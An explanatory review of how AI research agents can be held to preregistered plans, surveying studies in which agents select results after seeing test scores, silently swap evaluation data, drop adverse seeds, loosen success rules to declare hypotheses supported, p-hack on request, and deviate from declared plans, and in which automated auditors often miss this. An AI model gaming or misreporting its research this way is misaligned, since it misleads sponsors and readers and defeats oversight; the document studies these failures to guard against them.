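# Holding AI research agents to their preregistered plans

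## What does it mean to hold a research agent to its plan?

A research agent is an AI system that designs experiments, writes and runs their code, and reports its findings with little human help. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) define the term more broadly in their survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*, to include any system built on a large language model that chooses its own next action in at least one stage of research. Such an agent usually works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose operator controls the data, network, compute and records.

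*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., 2026) describes a recent example from the company Sakana AI. Several workers run in parallel, each in its own workspace, and go through a series of short research cycles. At the start of each cycle, an ideation agent that isn't allowed to run anything reads the history of earlier attempts and writes down a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and a list of criteria. An execution agent then writes variants of a program and scores them within a fixed budget. When the workers finish their cycles, the software picks the best correct program across all of them. Other agents compare it with baselines and with versions that lack one of its innovations, and a writing agent drafts the paper.

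This system writes a plan before each experiment, but the ideation agent has the earlier scores when it writes the next plan, and the paper is about the experiment that scored best. This is a sensible way to search for a good program, and when the system drafts its own task, it also checks that the final evaluation uses different data from the search. But it is a poor way to test a hypothesis, because the hypothesis keeps changing in response to the results.

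To preregister a study, a researcher files a dated statement of the hypothesis, design and analysis before knowing the results. According to *Big little lies*, a compendium of ways to squeeze significance out of data, medicine introduced the practice for clinical trials in the 1960s. Psychology adopted it much later, after replication projects had gone badly. In one project described by Vaccaro (2026) in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but 36% of the replications did. A dated plan separates confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory analysis, which draws hypotheses out of the data. Science needs both, but problems arise when researchers publish exploratory findings as confirmatory ones.

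A registered report adds a journal's promise to publish the study whatever it finds. *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) explains that researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before doing the study, and the journal makes this promise if it accepts them. Afterwards the researchers add results and discussion, and reviewers check whether they kept to the plan and whether the conclusions follow. Gundersen points out in a column for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that plain preregistration involves no review. He also looked for registered reports in the twenty top-ranked AI journals and found none, though more than 250 journals in other fields offered them at the time.

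### Why the date of the plan matters

A sponsor, such as a company training an agent or a laboratory commissioning a study from it, might give a null result (no effect found) as much credit as a positive one to reward sound work. Equal credit removes one reason to hunt for positive findings, and Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies of human subjects tend to report more nulls. The sponsor still has to check how the agent got its result. A p-value of 0.03 is decent evidence if the agent ran one test that it had described beforehand, but almost no evidence if it is the lowest from thirty tests. The two reports can be identical, so the sponsor can tell them apart only by the date of the plan and a record of what the agent ran afterwards.

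Null results need the same scrutiny, since a broken experiment can also produce one. Henderson and Chambers ask authors to plan "outcome-neutral" checks, which show that the study could answer its question. An agent that picks its check after seeing the results can pick one that passes.

*Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* applies to preregistration the rule that a measure degrades once rewards depend on it. The paper predicts that if registered studies earn badges and kinder reviews, some researchers will register after the fact, and the fraud will be easy to conceal. The rule may apply even more directly to an agent in training, because training pushes it towards whatever earns the reward.

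Researchers who work with human subjects cannot look at data they have not collected. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, stress that preregistration depends critically on this natural safeguard. In computational research, the data often already exist and an experiment may take minutes, so an agent can have its result before it starts writing the plan.

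### An example: does a probe beat a text classifier?

Take an agent whose task is to find out whether a language model's internal state gives away its false answers. The model's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that the agent trains on those numbers, and a text classifier sees only the words of the answer. If the probe detects false answers better, the activations hold something useful that the text classifier missed. Before the confirmatory run, the run whose result decides the claim, the agent commits to this plan:

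- The metric is AUROC.
- The agent trains and scores both detectors with 10 random seeds. A seed sets the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.
- The test data are 2,000 held-out questions, which the operator keeps from the agent until the confirmatory run.
- The claim counts as supported if the mean gain in AUROC is at least 0.02 and the one-sided p-value is below 0.05.

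AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but its meaning as a probability is easier to hold on to. Draw one false answer and one true answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives the false one the higher score:

AUROC = P(score of a false answer > score of a true answer)

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A gain of 0.02, say from 0.80 to 0.82, means the probe orders two more pairs in every hundred correctly. The one-sided p-value is the probability of a mean gain at least as large as the observed one if the probe had no real advantage. The plan needs both conditions because, with enough data, a gain too small to matter can still have a low p-value.

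A complete plan would also name the model, the layer that the probe reads, the text classifier and the statistical test, which is easy to overlook. Running ten seeds on the same 2,000 questions captures the variation from training but not the variation from sampling the questions, so a p-value computed over seeds alone can be too low.

Nobody can safely predict the result of this study, so it is worth registering. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. On HaluEval, a crude text-similarity score reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model's internals, because the prompts contained both the right and the wrong answer. On HaluBench, where the model answers freely, text similarity was no better than chance and the best probes reached about 0.91, though a trained text classifier might close part of that gap. In *Operational Proto-Introspection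 in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a probe on the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning reached 0.758, but a language model fine-tuned on the same tokens did about as well. An agent that chose its dataset and text classifier after seeing the results could argue either that probes outperform text-based methods or that they don't.

### Where the failures enter

The study has six steps: the agent comes up with an idea, tries it in a pilot run, commits to a plan, carries out the confirmatory run, analyses the output and writes the report.

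An agent can peek before it commits to its plan, most easily during the pilot. Henderson and Chambers recommend pilots for testing feasibility and working out the steps of the analysis. But suppose the agent scores both detectors on the held-out questions with a single seed, sees a gain of 0.03 and then files its plan. The plan then describes a result the agent has already seen. The agent would learn nearly as much from 300 of the 2,000 questions, so peeking has to include learning anything that closely predicts the results.

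Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, named the complete version of this "preregistering after the results are known", or PARKing. The researcher finishes the experiment, writes an introduction that fits the outcome, registers the plan and then publishes the old results as a successful prediction. Inventing data is easier, but Yamada argues that PARKing is less risky because it only stretches ordinary habits, while fabrication is plain misconduct and brings punishment. Someone with a finished survey and a draft manuscript can register the draft's introduction and methods, then recreate the data file afterwards. The file's date would not expose this, because anyone can change a computer's clock. Yamada concluded that journals and reviewers had no way to detect PARKing, and recommended replications and outsourcing experiments to laboratories with no stake in the outcome. Ikeda,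 Xu and colleagues (2019), including Yamada, later demonstrated the wider weakness of preregistration by using eight questionable practices to find support for an ad hoc hypothesis in a preregistered study.

Research agents change two premises of this argument by making cheating cheaper and supervision easier. Yamada expected such methods mostly from well-funded laboratories, since they involve throwing data away, but Vaccaro says that one more configuration in an experiment on AI models takes "seconds and pennies". Yamada also thought that nobody could fully prevent secret repetition unless third parties managed all the data from a researcher's experiments, and the operator of a sandbox can do that.

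At the moment of commitment, an agent can also file several plans and later show only one. Yamada uses the term overissuing for registering many nearly identical experiments and reporting only the successes. In the probe study, the agent might register eight plans, one per layer, and present only the layer that worked. Every plan would be accurately dated, so a reviewer who saw only the winning plan would have no reason to suspect that there were seven others.

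A silent deviation is a departure from the plan that the report does not disclose. It happens during the run or the analysis. Suppose seven of the ten seeds give a gain of 0.025 and three give none. The mean gain is 0.0175 and the claim fails. If the agent drops the three seeds as "unstable", the mean becomes 0.025 and the claim passes. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* describes the human equivalent, in which a researcher disappointed by a null result notices that the hypothesis holds within some subgroup. A vague plan makes silent deviation easier because there is less to depart from. *Big little lies* lists vague plans and quiet changes of analysis among the common defects of real preregistrations. Changing a plan is not wrong in itself. An agent may rerun a crashed seed, for example, if it discloses the rerun. Henderson and Chambers expect authors to record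 and report every change, and to ask the editor first if a change could affect the inferences.

The last practice is selective reporting, a term Yamada uses for leaving out data that contradict the hypothesis. Yamada also describes a related practice, "infinite re-experimenting", in which the researcher repeats one experiment until it gives the desired data. Our agent could draw ten new seeds each time the claim failed and report only the run that passed. Each run would follow the plan exactly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) lists this kind of after-the-fact selection among the failures it documents in existing systems.

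People can also select which outputs to report. Fujimura (2026) observes in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* that humans chose which outputs to show in earlier demonstrations of AI scientists. Fujimura instead reports all five consecutive runs of one system, including a pilot that was added to the count through a disclosed amendment to the preregistration. Outsiders can seldom check for this kind of selection. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

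### What repeated tries do to the error rate

Peeking, surplus plans and unreported runs do much of their damage through the same arithmetic. Suppose the probe has no real advantage. A single test then gives a false positive with probability α, the significance threshold, and a correct negative with probability 1 − α. For k independent tries these probabilities multiply, so all k come out negative with probability (1 − α)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

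1 − (1 − α)^k

At α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is about 34% for 8 tries and 64% for 20. It first exceeds 50% at 14 tries.

Real tries are rarely independent. Eight layers of one model, tested on the same questions, will tend to succeed or fail together, so the true error rate lies between 5% and 34%. The plan's demand for a gain of at least 0.02 can only lower it. Still, no reader would accept a 20% error rate labelled as 5%, and agents can push k far beyond eight. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes *autoresearch*, a program in which the agent edits the training code, does a short training run and discards the edit unless the score goes up. If such a loop scored itself on the held-out questions, k would grow with every change, including the discarded ones. Vaccaro shows that, across 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary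 number on a later estimate), language models showed a strong human-like effect, no effect or a reversed one, depending on the version.

Trying several plans is harmless if the reader knows how many were tried. With eight plans, testing each at 0.05/8, or 0.00625, keeps the overall chance of a false positive to at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another. This correction requires the true number of tries, which readers can't get from a report that leaves out the failures.

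A cryptographic commitment exposes later edits to the plan. A sandbox that seals the results and rules on pilot runs guard against peeking. A complete record of plans and runs exposes surplus plans and selective reporting, and an automated comparison of the executed code with the plan checks for silent deviation.

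## Do research agents choose what to report after seeing the results?

Holding an agent to its plan is only worth the effort if the agent would otherwise choose which results to report after seeing them. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether agents do this. Some gave agents a task without hinting at which result they wanted. Others stated a belief in the prompt or asked for results that supported a hypothesis. Whether agents select results depends heavily on the prompt, and also on which results the agent's software passes from one step to the next.

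### Variation between runs

Two runs of the same agent can reach opposite conclusions from the same data even when neither run selects which results to report. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents built on four language models almost 5,000 times. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and an estimand, which is the exact quantity to estimate. For a dataset on football referees, the estimand was the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. The agents decided everything else. On a question about television news and political views, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that passed an audit. The runs differed in their control variables, regression method, calculation of standard errors and pooling of election years. A complete set of such choices is called a specification.

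This kind of disagreement makes a single result less certain, but only selection biases results in a chosen direction. Suppose the true effect is θ, and each of k sound specifications gives an estimate that misses it by a random, normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the agent fixes one specification before it sees any results, its estimate is right on average. If it runs all k and reports the largest, the expected estimate is

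θ + c_k σ

where c_k is the average maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for 10 specifications and 2.51 for 100. In the probe study, with σ = 0.01 and no true gain, the best of 100 specifications would show an average gain of 0.025, which is enough to pass the plan's threshold of 0.02. Real specifications share their data, so their estimates tend to move together and the bias is smaller.

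Committing to one specification removes this bias but does not reduce σ, because another agent might have committed to a different specification and got a different answer.

### What agents do without a hint

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each system has to develop a classifier that labels rows of coloured shapes "accept" or "reject". The correct label depends on a hidden rule, such as whether the row has exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape.

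To detect peeking, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. In some runs they did this only in the validation and test sets, and in others they also did it in the training set. They didn't tell the systems. Nothing about an item reveals whether its label is a flipped one, and this puts a ceiling on honest performance. Say a classifier finds the true label with probability a, and the share of flipped labels is q. It matches the recorded label when it is right about an unflipped item or wrong about a flipped one:

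expected test accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

For q below one half, this is highest when a = 1, where it equals 1 − q. Even a perfect classifier would therefore score only 80% or 70% on average, so a system that scores far above that has probably used the test labels.

Each system did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71% against a ceiling of 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times and reported three perfect scores. When Luo and colleagues inspected these runs, they found no peeking. The systems had scored their classifiers on a subset of the data or on new data they had generated themselves. Agent Laboratory did this in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out too. Changing the evaluation data without disclosing it would be a silent deviation from a frozen plan.

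The label-noise test catches only peeking that pushes accuracy above the ceiling. A system that used test scores to choose the best of ten mediocre classifiers would pass it, so the researchers tested for that separately.

Both systems run many experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which ones to develop or report. From each of 20 projects per system, Luo and colleagues took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. If the scoring step did not use test scores, reversing them would not change its choices. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

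| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. No one had told the systems to favour good results. It was enough that their developers had built a scoring step that receives the test results along with everything else. But the experiment doesn't measure how inflated the systems' papers are. Validation and test scores usually agree, so choosing by either will often lead to the same experiment. The inflation is greatest when many candidates are nearly tied on validation and the choice between them depends on chance differences in their test scores.

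Some of the systems' other choices look suspicious but had nothing to do with the results. Luo and colleagues offered two equally valid accuracy metrics and arranged the noise so that one would come out worse. When the prompt listed a particular metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it came out worse. It had chosen the metric while drafting its plan. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst who lacks the skill to find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence decide. Choosing the first metric listed is poor judgement, but it doesn't favour any conclusion.

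The AI Scientist v2 also made a biased choice that a commitment would not have prevented. The researchers asked it to choose four of 20 datasets. When they listed the best known score for each dataset, 47% of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when they left the scores out. It chose the datasets before running anything, so it could have committed to them in advance. Someone therefore also has to judge whether the plan is a fair test, as reviewers do for a registered report.

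### What a stated belief does

People who use research agents often have an opinion about the answer, and they may reveal it in the prompt. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* using four disputed questions, such as whether coffee is good for health and whether immigration lowers public support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a persona, a short paragraph stating one side's belief. Every persona came with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none mentioned a desired result. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, with the earlier results in view, and then chose one of the 100 as its finding. There were 20 agents for each persona on each question.

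Agents with different personas reached opposing findings. On the immigration question, agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas differed by 2.0 percentage points in their estimates of how much welfare support changes for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. Among 42 human research teams with known views that had analysed the same survey, the gap was 2.8 points. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures across countries and survey years to remove any real relationship, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

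According to the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked their final specification. One such decision was whether to measure immigration as a stock (the immigrants living in a country) or as a flow (new arrivals). Stocks tended to produce negative effects and flows positive ones, and pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows. The agents also interpreted the same output differently. When a simple regression showed a negative association, an anti-immigration agent recorded it as evidence for its view, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and decided to control for them, and a careful human analyst might do either.

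The first-round result is encouraging for preregistration because it suggests that these agents' beliefs had little effect until they saw results. A plan frozen before then might have prevented most of the gap. But Miao and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicted the sign of an estimate from a description of the specification, with an AUROC of 0.92. An agent that had seen the logs of earlier analyses could therefore choose a specification likely to suit its belief without running it, so the operator has to treat those logs as results too.

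Other experiments found that beliefs had less influence. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used data from the same survey programme and told agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. They tested Claude Code with the newer model Opus 4.7, and Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, with GPT-5.5. The average estimate barely changed for either agent. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 5 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 4 of 20, up from 3, increases that could easily be chance. Bertran and colleagues likewise found only a modest difference between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and agents told that it was implausible.

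It is hard to say why the results differ. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with a neutral prompt. They also required ten rounds of exploration and a single headline result, so their agents had many chances to drift and had to choose one result to report. Alizadeh and colleagues let the agent decide how much to explore in each run, and compared the average of each run's estimates. The models also differed, although Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they replaced Claude Code with Codex running GPT-5.4.

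### What happens when the user asks for support

Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the agents a more direct instruction, to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align" with the hypothesis. Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and in 18 with this one. Codex went from 3 to 5. But Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. The share that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

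Claude Code reached opposite verdicts from similar numbers mainly by not stating in its plans what results would count as support. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans included such a rule, for example that at least four of six coefficients must be negative with a p-value below 0.05. (Another count in the same paper gives 12.) When the prompt asked for support, only 8 plans had a rule, and the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. Of the 12 runs without a rule, at least 10 declared support. The agent loosened a rule outright in only three cases. In one, it decided afterwards that 16 of 18 effects in the right direction amounted to support.

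A frozen plan that only listed the regressions would have done little to prevent this. A plan also has to specify which results would support the claim, as the probe plan does. Naming the estimand isn't enough either. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps between personas after telling every agent which quantity to estimate, and Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in all their runs.

Those runs included two personas that looked for confirmation. Bertran and colleagues told one to find specifications that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and openly encouraged the other to p-hack, which means trying analyses until one is significant. They compared the agents encouraged to p-hack with agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. The share of runs declaring support differed by 34 percentage points on the television-news question and by 66 on a question about whether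 AI assistance slows programmers down. The difference persisted among analyses that passed the audit.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* According to Miao and colleagues' summary, explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate their estimates in a way that resembled p-hacking, while neutral prompts or a hint of the desired direction caused only modest shifts. This fits the other findings fairly well. A direct request has a much more reliable effect than a stated belief, though Codex largely ignored even a direct request in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues.

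A user can also get a biased report from an agent that does nothing wrong. Claude Code declared support in 10% of its neutral runs. At that rate, 20 independent runs would produce at least one supporting report about 88% of the time. The analyses by Miao and colleagues took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68 each, so 20 runs would cost about $34. The user could then publish only a supporting report, with its genuine plan and working code.

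### Can a reviewer detect selection?

Luo and colleagues tested whether an automated auditor could find four flaws in the work of their two systems: poor choice of benchmark, leakage of test data, misuse of metrics and selection of results after the fact. For each flaw they assembled 200 examples, half with the flaw and half without. Some flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand and altered the logs to match. The auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. It caught 32% of the cases of selection after the fact from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code, while its rate of false alarms barely changed.

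That is a strong argument for demanding logs and code, but the auditor is still too unreliable to settle whether a particular project is flawed. With the full record, it caught 78% of the flawed examples overall and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if one project in ten had a flaw, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would have one. Flaws planted by hand may also be easier or harder to spot than ones that arise naturally.

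Reviewers of the persona experiment had a harder task. Miao and colleagues gave them roughly the detail that a published paper contains, and asked whether each analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 analyses. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of these, with three reviewers for each analysis, and a majority passed the analysis in 78% of cases. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another. The AI reviewer was no more likely to fail one side's analyses than the other's. It had little reason to, because each analysis was defensible on its own and a summary of the selected specification doesn't mention the 99 rejected ones.

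Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor the complete transcript of each run. It rejected 23% of runs with a neutral prompt and 57% of runs in which they encouraged p-hacking. The auditor checked for faults such as invented output or an answer to the wrong question, so agents that carefully selected which results to report could still pass. The higher rejection rate suggests that agents encouraged to p-hack also do sloppier work.

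Instead of looking for errors, Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the other results that the same data could have produced. They call their measure the m-value. Let T be the result of a specification drawn from a large pool that has passed review, and t the reported result. Then

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}

An m-value is like a p-value, except that it compares a result with those from other analyses of the same data, rather than from the same analysis of new data. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues had agents with pro, anti and neutral personas generate a pool of 4,392 specifications for about $100. If researchers picked specifications from this pool at random, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. Of 897 results from the human teams, 13.5% did.

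A small m-value is a reason to ask whether a result was selected, but it doesn't prove that it was. An expert may use a rare specification because the common ones are wrong. The pool also depends on which analyses the agents try, and about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never produced. However, when Miao and colleagues rebuilt the pool with Codex, the new m-values fell on the same side of 0.05 as the old ones for 93% of the results. The measure could be useful for studies that have no frozen plan, since anyone with the data can calculate it afterwards.

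Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, lets the agent search freely and then evaluates the result on a holdout, which is data kept out of the search. Luck that helped a specification score well on the search data will not carry over to the holdout. This check works only once, because if the agent sees the holdout score and resumes its search, the holdout becomes part of the search data.

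### Do the findings apply to current agents?

The evidence on agents that run machine-learning experiments is the oldest. Luo and colleagues tested two systems in 2025, and had to replace the coding model in The AI Scientist v2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini because the original was no longer available. Better models might stop replacing the data or following the order of a list. They are less likely to solve the selection problem, because the software would still give the test scores to the scoring step. Developers can fix this by withholding those scores.

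The 2026 experiments used newer models, but they all concern statistical analysis of existing data, mostly from surveys. An agent that trains probes can also change the seeds, layer and training settings, and can produce new results at any time. This gives it more results to select from, so these experiments may understate the problem. But a machine-learning experiment often has a standard metric and a fixed test set, which leaves less choice about what to measure.

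Companies have released newer models since these tests, and the results vary too much between models to extrapolate with confidence. Claude Code and Codex reacted quite differently to the same request for support. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, the auditor rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs under a neutral prompt and 48% of its runs under a prompt that encouraged p-hacking. For Qwen3 Coder, an open model from Alibaba, the figures were 29% and 84%. A model's good conduct under a neutral prompt is weak evidence of how it will behave for a user who wants a particular answer.

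An operator can check its own agent with little effort. The reversed-score test needs only a few logged experiments and access to the step that chooses between them, and the operator can repeat it whenever the model or software changes. Testing the response to a biased prompt takes more runs. With 20 runs per prompt, Alizadeh and colleagues could detect a jump from 10% to 90%, but a rise from 10% to 25% was indistinguishable from chance.

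## Do agents and human researchers carry out the plans they declare?

An agent can commit to a fair plan before it sees any results and then not follow it. Human researchers often depart from their plans too, even when those plans are public. Several teams have measured how often this happens by comparing published papers with the original plans.

### The human baseline

Researchers in a clinical trial judge the treatment by measurements called outcomes, such as deaths within a year, which they have to name in advance. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with a protocol from before the trial, or with the registry entry if they could find no such protocol. If a paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, so they measured only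 undeclared changes.

It found them in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes, which decide whether the treatment worked, and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, about five per trial.

These counts don't show why the authors made the changes, but Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that offers some evidence. Eight of the studies it covered had checked whether switching outcomes affected statistical significance, and found that it favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought the true figure was probably higher, since they often couldn't see everything the trials had measured.

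All five journals had endorsed a guideline that requires authors to disclose such changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent them a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter.

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The articles had 38 preregistered plans. The researchers excluded four because they could not reliably identify or reach the final version, and seven because basic details were missing, usually the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 (89%) had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed. Undisclosed changes affected the analysis in 13 studies,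 the rules for excluding data in 12 and the sample size in five.

The 89% includes trivial changes. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and said so in the paper. If they hadn't reported it, the extra child would have counted as an undisclosed deviation. But Claesen and colleagues were lenient about vague plans, recording no deviation when a plan was too vague to compare with the paper.

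Later studies also found departures from preregistered plans. Van den Akker and co-workers assessed 459 preregistered studies that had won a prize or a badge, according to *Olmo van den Akker*, a summary of a larger project by the graduate school IOPS. Van den Akker and Bakker (2024) report that inconsistencies were most common in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found only four manuscripts, 28% of its sample, that either followed the plan or disclosed every change.

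Some researchers may not disclose deviations from their plans because they expect disclosure to hurt them. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of respondents who had never preregistered a study worried that deviating from a plan would make the study less credible. Of those who had preregistered, 17% said they had experienced this problem. An agent could also learn not to disclose deviations if reviewers marked down its studies for disclosed changes during training.

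### Agents that receive a plan

In the largest study of agents, *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix faults in real software projects. The standard plan has four phases: navigate the code to find the fault, reproduce it with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The researchers compared this plan with seven variations, which removed the plan, dropped or added a phase, changed the order, or repeated the plan during the run. They tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

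They scored each run on three measures:

coverage = planned phases that occurred / planned phases

order = largest number of phases that first occurred in the planned order / planned phases

focus = planned phases / (planned phases + kinds of unplanned phase that occurred)

(The paper's name for the last of these is "plan phase fidelity".) The overall score is the geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)

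An agent that reproduces the fault before reading the code, but otherwise follows the plan, has three of four phases in order and scores 0.91. An agent that finds the fault, patches it and submits the patch without testing it scores 0.5 for coverage and 0.5 for order. If it did nothing outside the plan, its overall score is still 0.63, so even an agent that scores 0.75 may have skipped an important step.

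Liu and colleagues report average scores, not the number of violations of each kind. The averages below come from runs in which the software repeated the standard plan every five steps. In each cell, the first figure is for issues the agent solved and the second is for issues it did not solve.

| Model | Coverage | Order | Focus | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
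| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small completed nearly every phase in order but added others, often by running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini also added phases, and it usually skipped reproducing the fault. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added phases but left some out or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1's scores are hard to interpret, because under some of the altered plans it kept producing malformed commands until the run ended.

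Reminding the models of the plan, rather than giving it only once at the start, raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three. All four solved more issues with reminders. For most of them, the reminders seem to have helped the agent focus on the repair without making it follow the plan more closely.

When Liu and colleagues removed one phase from the plan, the agents generally did worse than with no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small tend to reproduce a fault even without instructions, but they did so less consistently when their plan omitted this phase. Adding a seemingly useful step could also hurt performance. When the plan told agents to run the project's existing tests first, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer issues, probably because the long test output distracted it. Agents that skip parts of a plan are evidently still influenced by it, so freezing a bad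 research plan could be worse than letting the agent work without one.

### Agents that write their own plan

A preregistering agent has to follow a plan it wrote itself. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using three models on four sets of tasks. The model first declared a general approach and wrote a plan. It then worked in an ordinary loop of looking at the latest observation, reasoning about it and choosing an action. The plan stayed in view, but nothing forced the agent to follow it.

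A program then matched the steps of the plan to the agent's actions. A run "maintained" its plan only if every step the program could score occurred in the declared order, though the agent could take extra actions between steps. The table gives the percentage of runs that maintained their plans.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
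| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's headline range of 22–45% for the first three sets excludes Gemma 4's result on software repair. For WebArena, the text gives figures of 66–69%, which are higher than those in the table.

The matching is also unreliable. On 100 household runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.35, so even people can find it hard to decide whether an agent carried out a loosely worded plan. A plan for a confirmatory run needs steps that a reader can check without much interpretation.

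Longer plans fared worse. On the household tasks, agents maintained 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of plans with six or seven. It is tempting to conclude that the agents forgot their plans as the runs went on, but an all-or-nothing measure falls with length anyway. If an agent carries out each step in its place with probability p, independently of the others, it maintains a plan of n steps with probability

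p^n

At p = 0.8 this gives 33–41% for four or five steps and 21–26% for six or seven. DeepSeek-V4's figures of 37% and 21% fit a constant error rate quite well. Gemma 4's fell much more steeply, from 50% to 5%. The steeper drop could be due to forgetting, but tasks that need longer plans may also be harder.

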